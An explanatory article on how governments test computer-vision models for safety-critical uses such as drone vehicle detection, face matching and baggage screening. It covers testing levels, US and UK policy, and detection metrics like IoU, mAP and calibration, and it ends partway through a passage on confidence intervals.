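# Testing computer-vision models for safety-critical government use

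## What is tested and why governments test it

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images and video. Governments use computer-vision models to find military vehicles in drone footage, match faces, and look for weapons in luggage. A mistake can kill someone, put the wrong person in jail, or let a bomb onto an aircraft, so officials need good reason to trust a model before they deploy it. Test and evaluation means measuring a system and judging whether it is fit for its intended use.

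A measurement, such as the share of trucks that a model found in 5,000 photographs, does not by itself show whether the model is good enough to use. To judge that, someone also has to know where the photographs came from, what could happen if the model misses a truck and who checks its output. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk. The system must stay within its defined scope, and the confidence must hold for the system's whole life. The definition refers to "unacceptable" risk because no system is free of risk. Some errors will remain after any amount of testing, and someone with authority has to decide whether to accept them.

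### Three vision tasks

Image classification assigns a whole image to one of a fixed list of classes. An airport could use a classifier to sort X-ray images of bags into "clear" and "search by hand". If the classifier misses a pistol, the pistol reaches the cabin. If it raises a false alarm, an officer spends a few minutes searching a harmless bag. When that happens with every fifth bag, officers stop taking the alarms seriously.

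An object detector draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each box a class and a confidence score. Armed forces use detectors to find vehicles in aerial video. If a detector misses an armoured column, the column may reach friendly troops without warning. A false alarm, such as labelling a farmer's lorry "military truck", can start a chain of decisions that ends in a strike on civilians.

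Face matching scores how alike two faces are. The model converts each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face, and then measures how close the two lists are. Police use it to compare a face from a security camera with a large gallery of stored photographs. A missed match leaves the suspect unidentified, and a false match can send officers to the home of someone who only looks like the suspect.

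In all three tasks, the model produces a score, and the agency chooses the threshold above which it acts. A lower threshold catches more weapons, trucks or suspects but also raises more false alarms. Testers can measure both effects at every threshold, but the results alone don't determine which threshold is right, because that depends on how the harm of a missed detection compares with the harm of a false alarm.

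### A vehicle detector, from delivery to decision

Suppose an army buys a detector to mark vehicles in video from a small drone. The vendor delivers the model as a file and claims it finds 92 per cent of vehicles.

To build the model, the vendor gathered thousands of aerial images and paid people to draw a box around every vehicle. A training program then adjusted the model's parameters, which are millions of numbers, until its boxes came close to the human ones. A model with so many parameters can also overfit, which means it fits incidental details of its training images, such as the colour of the soil at one test range, and then fails elsewhere. Because of overfitting, a score on the training images is almost useless for predicting how the model will perform on new ones. Developers therefore set aside some labelled images, called a held-out test set, and use them only for scoring. The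 tester treats these labels as correct and calls them ground truth.

It is hard to keep test images truly separate from training images. Neighbouring frames of drone video are almost identical, so if the vendor shuffles all the frames and sets aside a random tenth, nearly every test image has a near-copy in the training set. The 92 per cent then partly measures how well the model remembers its training images. Splitting by flight or by location is safer. Developers also gradually turn the test set into a kind of training data if they keep changing the model in response to test scores. *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a slide presentation by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), warns testers about the split that "you will almost certainly get it wrong the first time" and advises them to save some data for later.

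The army's own tester therefore starts again with new images, perhaps from the army's exercises. The tester usually has only the model and a labelled test set. The vendor keeps the training data, which may be its most valuable property, and seldom fully explains its design choices. Sometimes the tester does not have the model file either, and can only submit images and receive the bounding boxes the model produces.

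Without the training images, the army cannot confirm that the test images are new to the model, or see that the vendor trained on, say, forty thousand desert scenes and two hundred snowy ones. A low score on snow shows a weakness, but the tester can only guess whether training on more snowy images would fix it. For conditions missing from the test set, the tester has neither a score nor the training data from which to estimate one. More effort does not fully solve this. Kapusta and colleagues note that the data a tester needs can exceed what anyone can feasibly collect, and that small changes to an input may produce chaotic changes in the output. A good result in light rain is therefore weak evidence about heavy rain.

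Suppose the tester finds that the detector does well at noon and poorly at dusk. The vendor collects dusk images, retrains the model and delivers a second version. The tester must repeat the noon tests as well, because retraining changes the whole model and can damage what used to work. CDAO counts this feedback among the main benefits of testing, because developers can use the results to decide which data to collect and label next. It also warns testers that their first choice of metrics will be wrong.

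In the end, an official decides whether to field the detector, reject it, send it back, or field it with restrictions, such as using it only in daylight and having an analyst confirm every box. Restrictions narrow the defined scope to what the evidence covers. They work only if the people flying the drone know about them and follow them.

### Four levels of testing

A score on images measures only the model, but the army is fielding the model inside a drone, with people watching the screen. In May 2024 the Pentagon published four frameworks that divide testing along these lines, covering the AI model, systems integration, human-systems integration and operational testing (CDAO, 2024).

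The first level is the model and its data. Testers run the detector on stored images to examine accuracy, bias, resilience and drift, which is a change between the images used in testing and those the model now receives. Most of the methods in the coming sections, and most of the software, belong to this level. CDAO limited its shared testing tools to the model level, beginning with classification and object detection, because these tools can be reused across missions, while testing at the later levels requires knowledge of a particular mission.

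The next test, systems integration, checks whether the model works reliably and securely with the hardware and software around it. Suppose the tester scored the detector on frames 3,840 pixels wide, in which a typical truck was 40 pixels long. The drone's radio link cannot carry that much data, so the drone shrinks each frame to a width of 1,280 pixels before the detector processes it. The truck is now about 13 pixels long, so the earlier score no longer describes the model's performance, even though the model has not changed.

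At the third level, testers study how far operators trust the model's output, how much mental effort it takes to use, and whether they can see why the model marked something. These studies can reveal failures that don't appear in a test on stored images. A detector that looks excellent in a model report may still draw one false box a minute. Its operator then has to dismiss 360 false boxes over a six-hour shift, and may begin dismissing true ones out of habit. Another operator may trust the boxes so completely that he stops searching the rest of the screen.

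This level matters more as the human role shrinks. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 envisions a move from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them while a human monitors. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Even so, a person who monitors has less time to catch a false alarm than one who must start the action, so test results from operators who start the action would not transfer to operators who only monitor.

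The last level is the operational test, a trial of the whole system with its real users in realistic conditions. For example, vehicles hide under netting, crews are tired and the enemy jams the link. CDAO's presentation specifies representative missions and realistic adversaries. Testers assess whether the system is effective, whether it is suitable (crews can operate it and keep it running) and whether it survives attack. The older military distinction between developmental and operational testing is similar. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), developmental testers in the US Air Force check a system against its technical specifications and contract, while operational testers concentrate on tactics and operating concepts.

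Passing at one level does not guarantee passing at the next, because each level adds new causes of failure. Separate reviews can also leave a gap. Kapusta and colleagues describe a security team that probes a robot's software using familiar methods and a safety board that confirms its mechanical parts are reliable. The robot passes both reviews, but neither group has shown its camera a pattern designed to fool its vision model, which could cause an unsafe manoeuvre.

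Model tests are still needed alongside operational tests. A field exercise is realistic, but it might include only thirty vehicles on two days of good weather, while a stored test set can hold thousands of vehicles in every season. Field exercises also come late, when faults are expensive to repair. For that reason, the Department of Defense's guidebook for developmental testers, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), tells them to examine trust and human-machine teaming before the design becomes hard to change.

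### The rules that require testing

The four frameworks are guidance. CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation*, a resource page for Pentagon programmes, lists each under "What to Consider". Binding requirements come from elsewhere, and several are changing.

Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, dates from November 2012 and was last revised in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is intended partly to reduce the probability and consequences of failures, and it calls for rigorous verification and realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. According to *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a copy of the directive in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, senior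 officials must approve such a weapon before development and again before fielding, with some exceptions. A substantial change to its algorithms or its intended environment calls for a new approval.

The same vehicle detection model can fall under different rules depending on where the army uses it. The directive does not cover it on an unarmed surveillance drone. On an armed drone whose operator picks every target, the testing requirement applies but the senior review generally does not. If the software chooses the targets, both apply. A separate manual, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), sets procedures for operational tests of both AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

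The directive's 2023 wording may be out of date. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that on 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell on 3 September. The memorandum also requires tests of national-security AI for security and reliability, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would protect American and allied forces if a revision compressed testing. Outsiders have little means of judging this. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive's review to particular weapons.

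Civilian agencies in the United States work under a different document, memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It treats AI as high-impact when the output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. As issued, it required agencies to test such AI before deployment and monitor it afterwards, and gave them a year to comply. Agencies that could not see the model or its data had to test it another way, such as by submitting inputs and observing the outputs. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence published Joint Service Publication 936, on dependable AI in defence, in November 2024. It directs defence teams to test and verify AI throughout a system's life. Either document may have changed since publication.

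Requiring tests does not guarantee that teams do much testing. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, which a team needs to do to notice drift. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

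The Pentagon is also giving more weight to evidence from the field. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports on an October 2026 letter about Project Agincourt, Hegseth's programme to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems. According to the letter, "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems grow and which end. Combat is as realistic as a test can be, but its evidence comes too late to protect the first people a faulty detector misidentifies, which is the argument for gathering evidence earlier.

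### The kinds of evidence

An official deciding on the vehicle detector, a face matcher or a baggage scanner can use several kinds of evidence, each suited to a different question.

| Kind of evidence | Question |
|---|---|
| Scores on held-out images | How many objects does the model find, and how many of its detections are wrong? |
| Statistical analysis of the scores | How far might the real error rate lie from the measured one? |
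| Audits of the test data | Are the labels correct, and do the images represent the conditions expected in use? |
| Controlled image degradation | How much blur, fog or noise can the model take before it fails? |
| Deliberate attacks | Can an opponent hide an object from the model, or make it report one that is not there? |
| Mathematical proofs and statistical guarantees | For which inputs, or up to what error rate, can anyone guarantee the model's behaviour? |
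| Hidden benchmarks, chiefly for face recognition | How do rival models compare on images that no vendor has seen? |
| Field trials and records from use | Does the whole system work for its users, and does it go on working? |

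## How detection scores are computed and what they leave out

The vendor in the earlier example claimed that its detector finds 92 per cent of vehicles. That figure depends on what counts as finding one. A detector almost never draws the same box as the person who labelled the image, so testers need a rule for how close is close enough. They also need a rule for two boxes on the same truck, and a confidence score below which to discard boxes. Changing any of these can change the result, even if the model and images stay the same.

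### Matching boxes to objects

The usual measure of closeness is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area where the predicted and true boxes overlap ÷ total area the two boxes cover

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. Testers commonly accept a box if its IoU is above 0.5. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because two boxes of equal size must share two-thirds of their area to reach 0.5.

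*One Metric to Measure them All* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard way of pairing boxes with objects. Each object can match only one box. If several boxes overlap a truck well enough, the one with the highest confidence is a true positive (TP) and the rest are false positives (FP). A box on bare ground is also a false positive, and a truck that no box matches is a false negative (FN).

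Some testers depart from the standard scoring procedure. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) tested detectors for finding missing hikers from a drone. They reduced each detection to a point and accepted it if the point fell inside the labelled box or within 1.5 pixels of its edge. They counted a second point on the same person as a duplicate. The standard procedure would count it as a false alarm, so their false-alarm rates are not directly comparable with standard ones.

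The choice of rule can change a score considerably. For *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR*, Manzini and Murphy (2023) trained a detector to help search for Patricia Wu-Murad, a hiker missing in Japan. On one set of test images, the same model had an average precision (defined below) of 80.1 out of 100 under one evaluation scheme and 91.5 under another.

### From counts to average precision

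Three scores follow directly from the counts:

Precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP)

Recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the model detects. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low when either one is low. For example, a detector with precision of 1.00 and recall of 0.10 has an F1 of only 0.18.

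All three depend on the threshold. Suppose a drone image contains five vehicles and the detector draws seven boxes. The tester ranks the boxes by confidence, then checks them one at a time against the ground truth, recalculating the scores after each.

| Rank by confidence | Detection | Precision so far | Recall so far | F1 so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 2 | right | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
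| 3 | wrong | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 4 | right | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 6 | wrong | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 7 | right | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Each row shows the precision and recall the army would get if it set the threshold just below that detection's confidence. A threshold just below the fourth detection's confidence gives precision of 0.75 and recall of 0.60. Recall never reaches 1.00, because the detector draws no box on the fifth vehicle at any confidence.

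Plotting precision against recall for every row gives the precision-recall curve. Average precision (AP) is the area under it:

AP = sum over each step up in recall of (size of the step) × (highest precision at that recall or any higher recall)

Here recall rises four times, by 0.20 each time, so AP = 0.20 × (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.57) = 0.66. The final 0.20 of recall contributes nothing, because the detector never gets there. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of the APs for all the classes:

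mAP = (AP of class 1 + AP of class 2 + … + AP of class C) ÷ C

An mAP score usually carries a suffix that gives the IoU cut-off. For mAP@50, a box must have an IoU of at least 0.50 to count as correct. For mAP@50:95, the tester repeats the calculation at ten cut-offs, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and averages the results, which rewards tighter boxes. Researchers use both versions well outside the laboratory problems they were devised for. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) applies them to airport runways, and *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (2025) applies them to baggage X-rays.

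The area under the curve has more than one definition. According to *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018), the 2007 PASCAL VOC challenge, an early detection contest, sampled the curve at 11 levels of recall, while COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, uses 101. For the seven detections above, the 11-point method gives 0.69 and the 101-point method gives 0.67. The gap is wide because the example is tiny, but it is still a reason to check which software produced each score before comparing them.

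Interpreting a high mAP also requires knowing what served as ground truth. A demonstration for NRTK, a software toolkit that simulates sensor and weather effects, runs a detector on one clean drone image and treats the resulting boxes as ground truth. It then degrades the image and computes mAP against those boxes. According to NRTK's *Demonstrating Resolution and Noise Transformations*, the clean image typically scores close to 1.0. mAP computed this way measures how stable the detector's output is. If the detector missed a truck in the clean image, missing it again in the degraded image does not lower the score.

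### Small objects

IoU is harsher on small objects than on large ones. Take two boxes of the same width w and height h, and shift one by x pixels sideways and y pixels down:

IoU = (w − x)(h − y) ÷ [2wh − (w − x)(h − y)]

For a square box 100 pixels wide, a shift of 3 pixels in both directions gives 9,409 ÷ 10,591, or 0.89. For a box 10 pixels wide, the same shift gives 49 ÷ 151, or 0.32. The first detection passes easily, but the second fails and counts as both a false positive and a missed vehicle, even though an operator would see a box on the truck.

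In the earlier drone example, the radio link shrank a 40-pixel truck to 13 pixels. If the boxes are square, a predicted box shifted 3 pixels both horizontally and vertically has an IoU of 0.75 at the original size and 0.42 after shrinking. Some of the drop in measured performance would come from the scoring rule, and the tester would have to look at the boxes to find out how much.

Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, measured the effect in thermal images from drones, where a typical person occupies 12 by 19 pixels. They took detections that fell below an IoU of 0.5 and had no other person nearby to confuse the matching, and scored them again with a measure based on distance, the normalised Wasserstein distance (NWD). It judged 83.8 per cent of them correct. For boxes of equal size, NWD depends only on how far apart the centres are:

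NWD = e^(−d ÷ C)

In this formula, d is the distance between the centres in pixels, and C is a typical object size for the whole dataset, here 15.6 pixels. An error of a given number of pixels therefore lowers the score by the same amount for a small person as for a large one.

This remedy can accept badly placed boxes. With C at 15.6, NWD stays above 0.5 until the centres are 10.8 pixels apart, nearly the full width of a typical person in these images. A box could lie entirely beside one of the smallest people, about 4 pixels wide, and still count as correct. The 83.8 per cent figure also depends on the cut-off. At 0.3 it becomes 99.2 per cent, and at 0.7 NWD starts to reject detections that IoU accepts. Because C describes one dataset, testers cannot reuse it unchanged on images with a different mix of sizes.

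A simpler remedy is to lower the IoU threshold. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), a study of detecting small drones in the air, adds results at an IoU of 0.25 to allow for imprecise labels. At that threshold, two boxes of equal size need to share only 40 per cent of their area. That may be accurate enough to direct an analyst to the right part of the screen, but not to aim anything. The study also reports results separately by object size, which it measures after shrinking each image to the 640 by 640 pixels that the detector receives. Reporting results this way would have revealed the problem with the radio link.

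### Rare objects

Precision on a test set can be a very poor guide to precision in use, because targets make up a far larger share of test images than of the images seen in use. Suppose software cuts aerial images into tiles and raises an alert for each tile that seems to contain a missile launcher. It alerts on 95 per cent of tiles with a launcher and on 1 per cent of tiles without one. If half the tiles in the test set have a launcher, about 99 per cent of alerts will be correct. If one tile in 10,000 has a launcher in use, only about 1 per cent will be.

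In a million tiles there are 100 launchers, and the software finds 95. It also raises 9,999 false alerts on the other 999,900 tiles. Of 10,094 alerts, 95 are real, which is 0.94 per cent. In general:

Share of alerts that are real = p × D ÷ [p × D + (1 − p) × F]

Here p is the share of tiles with a target (the base rate), D is the detection rate and F is the share of empty tiles that trigger an alert. On a test set in which half the tiles contain launchers, the same software, with D and F unchanged, would have a precision of 99 per cent. For half of the alerts in the field to be real, F would have to fall from one empty tile in 100 to about one in 10,500. The same calculation applies to a face search through a large gallery of mostly innocent people.

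The search for Wu-Murad had an extremely low base rate, with one person to find in 98.9 gigabytes of imagery. Manzini and Murphy ran two versions of their detector over 18,759 images. The better version, which had a precision of 79 per cent on benchmark images under the stricter scheme, drew boxes in 1,377 of them, and people checked all of those images. Together, the two versions produced four images worth passing to the search team. Both often labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people. The detector also missed members of the search team who were walking through the pictures, so rarity does not explain all of its errors.

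F is hard to define for object detectors. A tester can count empty tiles, but a detector could draw a box anywhere in an image, so there is no natural way to count the places where it correctly drew none. Testers instead count false detections per image, per minute or per area. *An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models* (2024) describes a competition to find unexploded munitions on runways, in which the US Office of Naval Research used false alarms per area of runway. Commanders can use this rate to estimate how many false alarms to expect when clearing an airfield.

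Research on small infrared targets often measures false alarms by their total area as a share of the image. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) points out that this measure can undercount small false alarms and over-penalise large ones, even though each one takes an operator's attention.

### Whether 90 per cent confidence means 90 per cent correct

Operators naturally read the number beside each box as a probability, which is justified only if the detector is calibrated. A detector is calibrated if about 90 per cent of its detections with 90 per cent confidence are correct, about 60 per cent of those with 60 per cent confidence are correct, and so on.

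The usual measure is expected calibration error. The version for detectors (D-ECE) compares confidence with precision. The tester sorts detections into bins by confidence and computes:

D-ECE = sum over bins of (share of all detections in the bin) × |precision in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a detector produces 200 detections. In the first 100, average confidence is 0.90 but only 70 are correct. In the other 100, average confidence is 0.50 and 50 are correct. D-ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.10.

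AP does not measure how well a detector's confidence scores are calibrated, because it uses them only to rank detections. Dividing every score by ten leaves AP unchanged but lowers a detection's confidence from 90 per cent to 9 per cent. *Beyond Classification* (2023) compares real detectors with the same AP on medium-sized objects and finds that one is noticeably better calibrated.

D-ECE covers only the boxes that the detector drew, so a model that misses most vehicles can still score perfectly. The score also varies with the number of bins. Because it is an average, it can hide problems in parts of the image. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that detectors are generally worse calibrated at the edges of an image than in the middle. IoU's problem with small objects also affects D-ECE, because a detection normally has to pass an IoU cut-off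 to count as correct. Zhang and Su trained a detector with an extra penalty meant to improve calibration, using IoU to decide which detections were correct. The penalty made the model less confident in detections that were on target, and calibration error rose in all three groups of images they examined. In the group where people stood out least from the background, it rose from 0.069 to 0.076.

Developers can often correct calibration after training with little computation. In isotonic regression, they use labelled images to fit a rising curve that converts each raw score into the precision observed at that score. Kuzucu et al. (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, found that this produced a D-ECE on COCO more than 7 points (out of 100) lower than that of a leading method that builds calibration into training.

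Recalibration does not make the detector better at finding objects, and it works only for images like those used to fit the curve. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that, in the same study, isotonic regression improved calibration on foggy street scenes, but the fog still degraded the detector's ability to locate objects. Refitting the curve for new conditions normally takes labelled images from those conditions, which a newly deployed unit lacks. Testers also cannot assume that models always err towards overconfidence, since *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) finds that recent image classifiers tend to be underconfident on familiar images.

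Calibration also fails when targets are much rarer in use than in the test set. Suppose a tile classifier is perfectly calibrated on a test set where half the tiles contain launchers, so a score of 90 per cent means odds of nine to one. If it is then used in an area where one tile in 10,000 has a launcher, and launchers and empty ground look just as they did in the test, a tile that
 still scores 90 per cent has odds of only about nine to 10,000, or 0.09 per cent, of containing a launcher.

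### Thresholds and the cost of mistakes

An army fields a detector at one confidence threshold, while mAP summarises its behaviour at all of them. In the seven-detection example, AP is 0.66, but a crew whose threshold admits only the first four detections sees three vehicles and one false alarm. Oksuz and colleagues illustrate the problem with three sets of detections that have the same AP but very different precision-recall curves, each with a different weakness.

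Military testing used to be more specific on this point. According to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of software that finds targets in radar images, earlier researchers mainly reported the probabilities of detection and false alarm, and some detectors were designed to hold the false-alarm rate constant as conditions changed. In recent years accuracy and average precision (AP) have become the most common measures. AP makes it easier to rank models in publications, but an official judging how a system will behave in use needs the detection and false-alarm probabilities.

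Reporting precision and recall at the chosen threshold solves part of the problem, but a threshold chosen at one location may not work as well at another. Venkat and Anjali chose thresholds for YOLO11n, a small off-the-shelf detector, to give a target number of false detections per frame at one location. They fixed these thresholds before testing at new locations, as an army would have to do before a mission. At the new locations, the actual number of false detections per frame was 1.7 to 3.4 times the target.

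F1 also leaves out how much worse one kind of error can be than the other. In the table above, F1 is 0.67 after both the fourth and the seventh detection. At the fourth, the crew misses two vehicles and has one false alarm. At the seventh, it misses one vehicle and has three false alarms. The second result is better for a soldier in the path of the extra vehicle detected, but F1 is the same for both. *SULAND v2* (2026), a benchmark for finding landmines from drones and ground robots, notes that missed mines may have serious consequences, but it sets each detector's threshold where F1 is highest.

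Misses also tend to be harder to notice in use than misplaced boxes. *AegisBench* (2026), a test of drone search in smoke, rain and darkness, finds that detectors mostly fail by no longer detecting a person, rather than by misplacing the box. An operator can see a misplaced box, but a frame in which the detector has missed someone looks the same as an empty one.

One remedy is to put a price on each error:

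Cost = (cost of a miss × FN) + (cost of a false alarm × FP)

In the example, the lower threshold is better whenever a miss costs more than twice as much as a false alarm. The difficulty is agreeing on the price. For a landmine it might be a thousand to one. For a strike, a false alarm could be as bad as a miss or worse, and officials may be reluctant to write down the ratio. Oksuz and colleagues propose a different replacement for AP, which they call LRP error:

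LRP error = (sum of the location errors of the true positives + FP + FN) ÷ (TP + FP + FN)

The score's components show whether a detector's main problem is false alarms, misses or poorly placed boxes, and the threshold where the score is lowest can be used for each class. But the score still weights a miss and a false alarm equally. With perfectly placed boxes, it is 0.50 after both the fourth and the seventh detection, where F1 is also tied.

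The best recent evidence that standard scores can be misleading comes from driving. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how closely several scores correlated with the collision rate in a driving simulation, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.70 for mAP and 0.93 for a score that accounts for whether the predicted box covers the whole object as seen from the car and lies no farther away than the real object.

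They also retrained a driving model so that errors on the near side of an object counted more. Its collision rate on the test drives fell from 0.111 to 0.078 per cent, a cut of nearly 30 per cent, but its standard detection score also fell, from 52.4 to 51.5, and its tracking score from 37.0 to 36.2. A buyer who compared the two versions on those scores would have picked the one that collided more often. The differences in score are small, but the scores are averages over ten training runs of each version.

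Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their score can stop distinguishing between predictions once they satisfy its safety conditions, so an oversized box around a lorry may score as well as a precise one, even if it makes the car brake unnecessarily. The group that designed the score also ran the comparison with collisions, so the comparison was not independent. The score's weights are also specific to driving. In a targeting system, the most dangerous error may be labelling a bus as a military truck, at any distance.

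In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) sort errors into categories instead of weighting them. They calculate that a car at 30 kilometres an hour needs about 22 metres to stop, and they count misses within that distance separately. Among false detections, they separate "ghost" detections, which have nothing to do with any pedestrian, from boxes that are the wrong size or slightly out of place. This avoids having to agree on how much each error should count, but the boundaries between the categories depend on several cut-offs that they chose by experiment.

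### One average over many conditions

A single score also mixes conditions in which a detector works with those in which it does not. Venkat and Anjali filmed a person walking along a trail and checked how often the person was among the detector's 16 strongest detections. One configuration, which cut each frame into 24 tiles, succeeded in 92 per cent of samples filmed from a height of 117 metres and 4 per cent of those from 9 metres. A version of the detector with its original, general-purpose training succeeded in 88 per cent of samples from 9 metres and at most 16 per cent from 117 metres. Averaging over the heights would hide that neither version is usable throughout a flight.

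Clothing also affected the results. When a person in earth tones kept still, the best configuration succeeded in at most 7.5 per cent of samples from 60 metres or higher. In a bright vest, which missing hikers do not always wear, the same person was in the top 16 in up to 100 per cent of samples at 90 metres.

Reporting results by operating condition is therefore one of the most useful things a tester can do. It needs no new mathematics, but it does need a lot of data. Five heights, four kinds of weather, three kinds of terrain and two times of day make 120 combinations, so a test set of 3,000 vehicles has an average of 25 for each. Venkat and Anjali's groups for the motionless person ranged from 5 to 83 samples, all from one site. They could not tell whether height, clothing or posture caused the differences in results, because all three changed together from clip to clip. With groups this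 small, the uncertainty in each result can be larger than the differences between them. Testers can also break results down only by conditions that someone recorded.

### One object in many frames

Standard mAP treats every frame of a video as a separate photograph. Suppose ten trucks drive past a drone, each in view for 600 frames. One detector misses each truck in one frame out of ten. Another detects nine of the trucks in every frame where they appear but never detects the tenth. Both have a recall of 90 per cent, but only the first has shown the operator every truck.

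Counting false alarms frame by frame also leaves out whether they are separate errors or one error that persists. In one of Venkat and Anjali's tests, the best system made 0.64 false detections per frame, or about 77 a minute at two frames a second. They warn that this is not a count of distinct alerts, because one rock can set off the detector in frame after frame. Persistence can also make a false alarm worse. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the example of a phantom object that stayed about 20 metres ahead of a car for 19 seconds, or 39 frames. Such a run of errors could make a car brake unnecessarily, while the same number scattered over unrelated moments might have little effect.

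The remedy is to score tracks, which a program called a tracker builds by linking detections of the same object from frame to frame. Testers count how many vehicles the tracker followed, how soon it picked them up and how many false tracks it started per hour. They can also count split tracks, where one truck appears to the operator as several, and confused tracks, where the tracker swaps the identities of two trucks.

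Track scores are closer to an operator's experience, but they take more work because someone must label which box belongs to which vehicle in every frame. The tester must also set arbitrary rules again, such as whether picking up a truck in four frames out of 600 counts as finding it. A poor score may be due to the tracker rather than the detector. The sample is also smaller, since the ten trucks above supply 6,000 boxes but only ten tracks. Better track scores don't necessarily mean better safety either. In Liao and colleagues' experiment, collisions fell even though the tracking score also fell.

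### A real requirement: 85 per cent

In 2025 US Special Operations Command sought computer-vision models for its unmanned systems, to detect and classify objects at sea. Its unmanned-systems programme, UxSAI, published what it wanted in *Computer Vision (CV) Inference Engine and Model Training for Unmanned Systems*. For testing, it was "looking for Precision, Recall, and F1 scores to be above 85%".

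The F1 requirement is redundant because F1 always lies between precision and recall, so it must be above 85 per cent if both of them are. The precision and recall requirements are ambiguous because the document omits details needed to interpret them. It sets no minimum IoU, so a vendor could use 0.5 or 0.25. It does not specify whether precision and recall must pass 85 per cent at the same confidence threshold, or whether the vendor may choose that threshold after seeing the results. It also sets no minimum object size, although detecting a patrol boat 10 pixels long is a very different problem from detecting one 300 pixels long.

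It also does not list the classes or include a rule for combining their scores. Suppose a test set contains 900 cargo ships and 100 small fast boats, and the model finds 95 per cent of the cargo ships but only 20 per cent of the boats. Overall recall is 87.5 per cent, so the model passes.

The requirement does not specify how much of the test footage should be empty, which is its most serious omission for a system that will watch open sea. A model that finds 90 of 100 boats in 200 frames and draws ten false boxes has precision and recall of 90 per cent. If it draws false boxes at the same rate over 20,000 frames containing the same 100 boats, it will draw 1,000 of them, and its precision will fall to 8 per cent. UxSAI asked vendors to describe how their systems cope with different weather and lighting, but did not tie the 85 per cent figure to any mix of conditions or number of images. It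 also asked them to report their models' "confidence levels" and explain why these were good, although high confidence is a merit only if the model is calibrated.

UxSAI used the figure to sift proposals and said it would run the selected models itself rather than rely on vendors' claims. Its list of measures for that stage covers much of what the 85 per cent leaves out: precision-recall curves, missed detections, false-alarm rate, track splitting, track confusion and track accuracy. It published no pass mark for any of them. SOFWERX's *Computer Vision Inference Engine and Model Training for Unmanned Systems Assessment Event* (2025), a summary by the competition's host, says that 100 submissions arrived, 12 vendors briefed officials in October 2025, and the evaluation team then ran models through its own tests, with a final choice due in early January 2026.

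A tighter requirement need not be much longer. For example, it might set a minimum recall of 85 per cent for every listed class of vessel more than 15 pixels long, at an IoU of 0.3 and a threshold fixed before the test, with no more than two false tracks an hour over open water, by day and by night. These numbers are illustrative, and the right ones depend on how many false alarms a crew can handle and how much harm a missed boat could do.

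## How much a test score can prove

US Special Operations Command wanted recall above 85 per cent. Suppose a tester shows a model 100 images, each of a different boat on a different day, and the model finds 90 of the boats. That score is above the threshold, but another 100 boats would probably have produced a slightly different one. A model that finds only 85 per cent of boats in the long run would by luck find 90 or more out of 100 in about one test in ten.

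A confidence interval turns this sampling error into a range of plausible true rates. For a proportion such as recall, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

Ends of the interval = [s + z²/2n ± z × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

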